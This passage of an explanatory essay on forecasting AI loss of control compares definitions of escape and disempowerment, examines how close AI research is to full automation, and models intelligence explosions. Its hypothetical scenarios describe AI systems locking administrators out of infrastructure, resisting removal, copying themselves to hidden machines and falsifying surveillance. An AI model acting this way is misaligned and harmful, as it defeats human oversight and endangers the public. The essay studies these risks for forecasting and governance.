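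He then divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, which result from how AI systems interact or from people's dependence on them. An adversary adapts to each countermeasure, so responders need to escalate in planned steps. An accident, he argues, stops once something breaks the connections that drive it, so automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt stock trading or shut down a nuclear reactor are more suitable. Each type has three classes of severity.

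| Class | Adversarial: planned escalation | Accidental: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AIs as a countermeasure | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cutting off networks and compute, with an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks, emergency controls on compute |
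| 2 | Shutting down power and production, even at catastrophic cost, to prevent an existential outcome | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders |

Cotra's event fits roughly in the category where recovery is impossible. Gruetzemacher thinks recovery in some of these cases would become very expensive instead of impossible if people kept a physical means of switching off power stations, and if autonomous machines ran only with cryptographic permission that people controlled. Whether a population of AIs is robust therefore depends on how people have built their infrastructure as well as on how capable the AIs are. He also separates impossible recovery from extinction, because in some of these futures people would survive but be marginalised and unable to regain control.

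### Starting from what control is

Most of these definitions take for granted that readers know what control is. Chin and colleagues, who define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, list four things that anyone in control must have:

1. They can set goals and change them later.
2. They have a working control loop, which means that they can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene.
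3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The technical term is requisite variety.
4. The people and systems they rely on have goals that fit well enough with their own.

Control can fail at any of these points. Suppose a government orders its armed forces to destroy a rogue AI population. If the AIs have falsified the satellite images, the control loop fails at sensing. If they can copy themselves faster than the military can find the copies, the government lacks capacity. If officers secretly side with the AIs, their goals conflict with the government's. These failures have the same outcome but need different remedies.

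Some events are loss of control under this approach but not under Cotra's, and vice versa. In this approach, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. Chin and colleagues think that AI far below superintelligence can cause such losses, and that they have been possible for a long time. People might also keep control of what they care about without controlling the AIs. If an invulnerable population of AIs stayed in its bunker and studied mathematics, Cotra's event would have happened, but farmers could still grow food, parliaments could still pass budgets, and humanity would have kept most of its control.

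This definition is a poor basis for a yes-or-no forecast because control comes in degrees and depends on whose goals are at stake. It is more useful for working out what went wrong.

### The point of no return and permanent disempowerment

One older idea concerns humanity's position more than the state of the AIs. In a 2020 blog post, *The Date of AI Takeover Is Not the Day the AI Takes Over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that planners should focus on an AI-induced point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He thought this day might come years before superhuman AI.

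By that standard, it could be too late while every AI still ran on its owner's servers and a technician could switch any of them off. For instance, the companies and governments in charge might no longer listen to warnings, with nobody able to make them. So the point of no return could come well before Cotra's event. It is also harder to observe, because it depends on what people could still achieve, which they may learn only by trying and failing.

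Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, set a later and much higher threshold in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In one step of his argument, misaligned AI systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. In the next, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. A single fortified AI population would not meet that condition if most people's lives and institutions carried on around it. Carlsmith treated the claim that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe as a separate step, so his argument does not assume that losing power means dying or is necessarily a disaster.

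### One scenario under different definitions

Stix and colleagues discuss CyberChain Reaction, a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Operations at hospitals and ports slow severely. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

The EU code's wording applies as soon as the administrators are locked out. Stix and colleagues think the 2025 wording of Bengio's report also applies, because for a time there is no clear path to regaining control. Whether the 2026 wording applies depends on whether the recovery was extremely costly or just slow. SB 53 would cover the case if someone died or was injured, which is likely when hospitals stop working properly. Apollo's researchers class it as bounded loss of control. Under Gruetzemacher's scheme, it would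 be an adversarial incident, since the AI resists removal. It does not meet Cotra's definition, because people recovered the systems without help from the armed forces, and it falls far short of Carlsmith's permanent disempowerment.

A different ending would reverse several of these results. Suppose the AI releases the hospitals within minutes, before anyone is hurt, copies itself to hidden machines that even a full military search would never find, and then does nothing more. Cotra's event has now happened, and the 2025 wording still applies. The injury condition in SB 53 is not met, and the damage could be below Apollo's threshold of $1.4 billion. A legislator concerned with public safety might reasonably worry more about the first ending, while a forecaster of existential risk might worry more about the second.

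### Takeover and gradual loss of influence

Cotra did not forecast an AI takeover, which many people would consider the more natural question, because she finds the term too unclear. For the same reason, in her New Year post she preferred self-sufficient AI as a milestone to the question of whether AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She wants a milestone to be fairly well defined, closely connected to the danger, and vivid enough to show how deeply people disagree about the near future. Her loss-of-control event only partly meets these criteria, since nobody may ever attack the AIs to find out whether they would survive.

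A sharp test also misses slow changes such as gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and others, whose paper Chin and colleagues summarise, trace it to incentives. For example, a government funded by automated companies depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. Chin and colleagues also describe how Adam Bales divides disempowerment into domination, in which AIs exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which people lose the power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Only domination looks much like a conventional takeover.

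An army could do little about the other two. It could bomb data centres, but if people relied on them for food, medicine and wages, the attack would destroy the things it was meant to restore. The army would also take its orders from the state whose interests had drifted. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as accidental, and therefore as something circuit-breakers should handle, but it is doubtful that they could. One of his examples is a society that can no longer decide collectively to switch its AI systems off, and such a society might also be unable to install a circuit-breaker or leave it in place once it had tripped.

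The best argument for broader definitions is that a government watching only for Cotra's event could find no rogue AI population and still preside over a country where people no longer mattered to most decisions. Her 0.5% estimate does not cover that process, which would probably take much longer than a year anyway.

Stix and colleagues worry, however, that loose definitions encourage people to raise the alarm over minor incidents, which could make the serious danger seem speculative. They left human disempowerment out of their review because it was too uncertain, although they acknowledged that loss of control can happen gradually and that nobody may be able to say when it happened. That would make a forecast with a deadline hard to resolve. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest estimating how far people have been disempowered, and forecasters would need some such measure before they could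 ask about gradual loss of influence as precisely as Cotra asks about escape.

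## What full automation of AI research means and how close it is

Cotra's main scenario for unrecoverable loss of control begins when AI systems take over AI research. She counts this as having happened once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%.

The test has other weaknesses besides its arbitrary threshold. Cotra did not specify how long after the firing to measure progress. A company might keep improving for weeks by finishing experiments that its researchers had already planned, so a fair test would have to last until those plans ran out. Benchmarks also favour skills that are easy to score, so a company could keep gaining on them while losing its ability to find new research directions.

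No company is going to run this experiment, so forecasters have to infer the answer from how much AI helps researchers now and how often it still needs their help.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a spring 2026 post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pointed out that removing the people from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. Her example is farming. Farmers today have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve, just as people would have in the year 1000. She described three thresholds that a sector could cross as its machines learn to do without people:

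- Adequacy: the machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would raise output.

AI has already achieved supremacy in chess. A person with a chess program can draw against another program only by deferring to their program on every move, so including the person adds expense without improving the play.

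The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without modern machinery and would fall by 100% without people. A tractor needs a driver, and a farmer without a tractor can work very little land.

In the table below, people and machines together produce 100 units. The farming row follows Cotra's example and the other numbers are hypothetical.

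| Situation | People alone | Machines alone | Loss from removing the machines | Loss from removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | Under 10 | 0 | Over 90% | 100% |
| Just past adequacy | 60 | 5 | 40% | 95% |
| Just past parity | 30 | 35 | 70% | 65% |
| Passing Cotra's 25% test | 10 | 80 | 90% | 20% |
| Just past supremacy | 5 | 105 | 95% | None (output rises by 5%) |

Most measurements of AI's contribution to research estimate how much progress would be lost without AI. For example, if AI has doubled a company's pace, the company would lose about half its progress without it. The 25% test depends on how much progress would continue without the people, which these measurements don't show.

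### Cotra's dates

In the spring, Cotra thought AI agents were clearly making AI companies more productive but had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if giant teams of agents replaced every human researcher and engineer, the agents would get catastrophically stuck and progress would stop within weeks.

She was not sure of this, because tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. She would not have been totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to do so within a couple of years if it had not. She also thought people would find it hard to tell when it happened, since no company would bother to hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

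She guessed that parity might come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy less than a year after that. Counting from spring 2026, that puts adequacy at about 2028 or earlier, parity at around 2030 and supremacy at around 2031. The last step is short because AIs at parity would do the work of millions of researchers, compared with the thousands working today.

Cotra described her 25% test as somewhat beyond parity, so these dates imply that she expected AI to pass it in about 2030. Her 10% for the end of 2026 was the chance of much faster progress.

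### Who writes the code

People often confuse three claims: that AI writes most of the code at leading companies, that AI speeds up their research, and that the research would continue without people. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI wrote most of the code, at least at Anthropic, and good evidence that it sped up research, though nobody knew by how much. No public evidence showed that a leading company's research could continue without people at close to its current pace.

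Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). In August, Der Spiegel (2026) reported a figure of more than 80%, but said Anthropic's developers have to check this code line by line because the AI too often invents something that does not work. People also still decide which part of the code the AI should improve.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. Wiblin notes that as AI takes over programming, staff spend less and less time on it and are left with the work that AI does badly. He thinks some of that work might not be automated until many years after programming is.

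According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI processing a day at the prices customers pay.

These numbers measure how much the agents were used, and an hour of an agent's running time could be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's work. OpenAI expected its overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

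Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says Google DeepMind seems the most cautious of the three companies about automating research. He notes in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that even DeepMind wants, when feasible, to automate alignment research, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend.

### Longer tasks and a scale that ran out

METR's best-known measure of AI agents is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete about half the time. A task's length is how long it would take a human expert. METR applies the measure mainly to software tasks.

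Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few tasks hard enough for it. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

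According to Wiblin, the best models had effectively reached the top of the scale by July. People could say that these models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, but METR had no standard tasks hard enough to measure their limit.

Cotra suspected that the length of a task might soon matter less. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a month's work divides quite well and a year's work nearly always does. She compared a large software project to a school arithmetic test, which is really a hundred separate thirty-second tasks. If most big projects are like this, AIs that can consistently finish 80-hour tasks could carry out a project of any size, with some of them acting as managers who divide up the work. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

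The time horizon may also make AI look more capable than it is. Wiblin points out that the tasks are clearly specified, and that the people METR compares the AI with have never seen the code. Someone who worked on that code every day might need as little as a tenth of the time.

A company with no staff would also need an AI that succeeds far more than half the time. METR's rule of thumb is that an AI that succeeds half the time always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but the company would still need people or a better AI for the tasks it never completes.

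### How much AI speeds up research

Few controlled experiments have been done, and new models quickly make their results out of date. In METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

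A later METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Both studies measured programming, so they don't show how much AI speeds up research at a company like Anthropic.

The 2025 trial is a good reason to be wary of staff estimates of their own productivity. In September 2025, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool gave a median estimate that AI made them 1.25 times as productive. By April 2026, an Anthropic staff survey found an average estimate of 4 times. The Indian Express reported that in October, staff who used the company's best internal model gave an average estimate of about 12 times.

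METR gives these answers little weight. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because staff had answered them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

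A company can speed up much less than its employees do on the tasks where AI helps. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and doesn't help with the rest. The remaining 45% takes as long as before and the accelerated part takes under 5% of the original total time, so the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Experiments that have to wait for scarce chips would limit the gain in the same way.

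METR also estimates that, overall, Anthropic's AI progress has become twice as fast. It plotted the scores of the company's models, including unreleased ones, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

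METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae also reports some of METR's doubts about its calculation. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow.

The share due to AI matters because Anthropic has promised to have specific security and monitoring measures in place by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR later concluded that Anthropic's public report from that month had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development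 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

In November Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central figures are a pace 1.9 times the old one, with 80% of the increase due to AI. AI alone would therefore bring the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, slightly short of a doubling. The uncertainty is easily large enough for Cotra to be right.

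If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, removing it would slow the company by roughly 40%. Parity would therefore require that removing the people slow it by less than 40%. To pass the 25% test, the AIs working alone would have to maintain more than three-quarters of the current pace. That pace is about twice what it was before October 2025, so the AIs would have to improve Anthropic's models about one and a half times as fast as the whole company did then.

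### Whether research would continue without people

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

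Even the intern-level agents need a lot of supervision. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how well its agents handled researchers' requests. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Without that help, the agents would have succeeded considerably less often. People at OpenAI also still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

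Agents do best where they can check their own work. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave agents two enormous software projects with easily tested results, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. He also gave them an AI research task, improving something that people had already optimised well, and they made only as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They struggled to find good ideas and to choose which ones to investigate, and spent most of their time on small adjustments (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026).

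Clark lists similar results. On an Anthropic test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But when AI systems had to decide how to train small models to do better on a range of benchmarks, the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while the versions trained by human researchers scored 51%.

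He argues that this weakness may not matter much, because most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with only an occasional radical idea. If so, AI systems that lacked originality could still improve themselves, though more slowly. This is a good argument that AI research could reach adequacy without much creativity. It is a weaker argument for passing the 25% test, because a company would also have to keep most of its speed.

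AI's judgement shows signs of improving. In August, one of the AI Futures forecasters cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research would work, at least on tasks with checkable answers. At Anthropic, a team of AI agents beat a human baseline on a small problem in AI safety research, but an Anthropic researcher chose the direction, and the method did not carry over to a full-scale model.

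*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that METR had concluded AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training the company's models on its own. This is the most direct evidence against full automation at Anthropic, but it does not rule out adequacy, since AIs that made only minor contributions would still make some progress.

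### How the forecasts moved during 2026

Forecasters use several different milestones for the automation of research, and some are much easier to reach than others.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Progress slows by less than 25% without the technical staff | 10% by the end of 2026 | January, and again in March |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | Spring |
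| Clark | An AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | Over 60% by the end of 2028, but not in 2026 | May |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely during 2027 | November |

For most of the year, the AI Futures Project focused on an easier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in programming alone, so a company could reach it and still depend on people to decide what to build and which experiments to run.

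The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's by a similar amount. Their main evidence had been METR's time horizon, but they were unhappy with it. They did not know what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite number would be enough.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. The three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved slightly earlier.

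They preferred the method based on programmers' speed. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the method assumes that u − 1, the gain from AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19) months, or about 21, and gives a date of spring 2028.

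The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the lowest figure from METR's later study of developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value of u. From 1.04, with the same doubling time, the gain would take about 45 months and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030.

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's forecasts much more. In August the forecasters judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November.

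They now focused on the milestone in the last row of the table, which they call a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. A company with such an AI could still fail Cotra's test, since adding people might greatly speed up the AIs' work.

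Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors. They had not worked out why their model had been so wrong. The biggest reason for their new dates was METR's estimate for Anthropic.

If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times, and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for 2026, according to thezvi, so forecasters would have had little reason to change their dates over a result that low.

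## How automated AI research could speed itself up

In Cotra's main route to unrecoverable loss of control, only about half a year passes between the automation of AI research and AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. AI would be unlikely to improve that much so quickly at recent rates, so the route also requires progress to accelerate sharply after automation, with each improvement in AI bringing the next one sooner.

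### Good's argument and its modern version

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument depends on repetition, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and so on.

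Even if each machine designs a better one, that does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists several critics, including David Thorstad, who think arguments like Good's rest on poorly supported assumptions about accelerating growth.

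The modern version therefore tries to calculate whether the gains would shrink or grow. It usually concerns software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that companies use to train and run AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain why. A company can put better software to work almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Their version has four steps:

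1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research.
2. A company runs as many of them as its chips allow.
3. They make AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers or train better ones.
4. The larger or better workforce finds the next improvement sooner, and the cycle repeats.

The workforce in the second step could be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens per task, working for up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this number gives 20 million researchers, though the team thinks the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models, and it includes chips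 that OpenAI also needs for its customers.

### A model of the feedback loop

Most researchers who study this feedback loop use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation. In the AI version, A is software efficiency, or how much useful work AI does with a given amount of compute. R is research input, which at first means the work of human researchers. The growth rate of A is

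k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some problems are hard to divide up.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. AI researchers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same research effort produces half the growth rate it did before.

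As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, because doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the input makes software four times as efficient, which provides four times as many AI researchers for the next round. If r is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the number of researchers, so each round adds too few to keep progress from slowing.

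### Why r above 1 may be too slow

Suppose AIs have just taken over all the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes three months. The table shows the model's predictions for three sets of values. For comparison, if efficiency kept doubling every three months, software would be 4 times as efficient after six months and 16 times after a year.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after 6 months | Efficiency after 12 months | What happens eventually |
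|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 times as long | 5.8 times | Already infinite | Diverges after about 10 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long | 4.2 times | 23 times | Diverges after about 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long | 3.7 times | 11 times | Keeps slowing down |

In the first row, the doublings take 3 months, 2.1 months, 1.5 months and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but their times add up to 3/(1 − 0.71), or about 10 months. At that point the model predicts infinite efficiency, which mathematicians call a singularity.

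After six months, however, the three cases are still close together. When r is 1.2, software is 4.2 times as efficient, compared with 4 times without acceleration. An outside observer could not tell the difference. An r above 1 therefore does not ensure an explosion within the half-year that Cotra's route allows. To diverge in six months, the first case would need its first doubling to take less than about 54 days, and the second less than about 12 days.

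The speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. If λ is 0.24 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.2, but the model takes about nine years to diverge.

The examples leave out how the size of the new AI workforce would affect the initial pace of research, which they set at one doubling every three months. If automation suddenly increased research input a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, research would immediately go 63 times as fast. The first doubling would take about a day and a half instead of three months, and the case with an r of 1.2 would diverge in about three weeks. For a forecast with a short deadline, the size of this first jump can matter more than r.

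### What ends the acceleration

Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes AI could become infinitely efficient, and he treats the singularity as a sign that the model must stop working before then. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computers face physical limits and any given task needs some minimum amount of computation. Progress would then level off, but it could still be dramatic if software could first become thousands or millions of times as efficient.

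Ord identifies another limit, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. The standard model treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real improvements come in steps, because someone has to design a system, train it and put it to work. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round, although growth could still become faster than any exponential.

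Generation time matters for Cotra's route even though the route does not require a singularity. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. If every round needed a new run of that length, at most two would fit into half a year, and each would have to produce a huge improvement.

There are ways to reduce the delay from long training runs. A company can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training would shorten the next run. Some improvements, such as faster code for running a model, need no training at all. But Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these methods can help, and they found no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

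### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software efficiency and research input have grown. If both grew at the same exponential rate, r would be 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote an influential March 2025 report on how automated AI research could speed itself up for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied several areas of AI. Tadepalli (2026) compares these results with his own in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

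| Study | Central estimate of r | Range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Software in several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running AI models |

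Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. It may be too high because it comes from a period when companies also greatly increased their compute. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better software may have required growing compute, in which case r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips.

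The true value of r could also be higher or lower than these estimates for other reasons. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting authors on published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work people did. Economists have tested the underlying model mainly on industries that grow by a few per cent a year, and it may not apply to a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

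Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate how fast an explosion might be. With λ at 1.40, β at 1.01 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year of progress at the present pace would take five weeks. This probably overstates the speed in one respect, since a λ of 1.40 means doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months.

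Although either result would be an extraordinary change, it would be much too slow for Cotra's main route. But the calculation starts from the present pace of progress, so it leaves out any sudden jump when AIs take over the research.

### Forethought's simulations

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also for Forethought, include the initial jump in research speed from full automation in their simulations. The results depend mainly on the size of that jump, the value of r, and how far software is from its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in that time.

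These probabilities assume that AI has already fully automated AI research, so anyone using them for Cotra's forecast would have to multiply them by the chance that full automation happens early enough. Three years of progress in one year is only a threefold acceleration on average, and whether that would produce AI that could defeat an army depends on how capable the AIs were at the start.

With his newer model, Tadepalli questions an assumption behind most of this work, that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

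He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AIs can do with a given amount of compute, on the tasks they can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone would force the company to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

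Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon. He estimates that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. An explosion requires a return above 1, and the return for capability is well above that, at 3.45. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold.

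Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and 49% produced an explosion. He says the data are too poor to treat that figure as the probability of one. The result is more useful for showing what researchers should measure. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### How fast AI software is improving

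Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates for training that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to 10-fold a year for the whole process of developing a large one. A widely used estimate from 2024 is threefold a year, but it covers only the first stage of training.

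In December 2025, Ho and another group of colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which combines the results of many AI tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year, or doubling roughly every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this doubling time.

The value of r depends heavily on which estimate of annual progress is used. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, threefold annual progress gives an r of about 1.3, sixfold gives 2.1 and tenfold gives 2.7. These figures are probably too high, because part of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, which this calculation leaves out. If total research input, including chips, grew threefold a year, the same progress estimates would give 1, 1.6 and 2.1.

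AI companies know much more about this than outsiders do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in AI capabilities. He said most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high.

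This suggests that outsiders may have underestimated software progress. They generally calculate it as the improvement that extra compute cannot explain, so if the models used less compute than outsiders thought, more of the improvement must have come from software. That would be evidence for a higher r. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the main objection to a software explosion.

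### Whether experiments need too much compute

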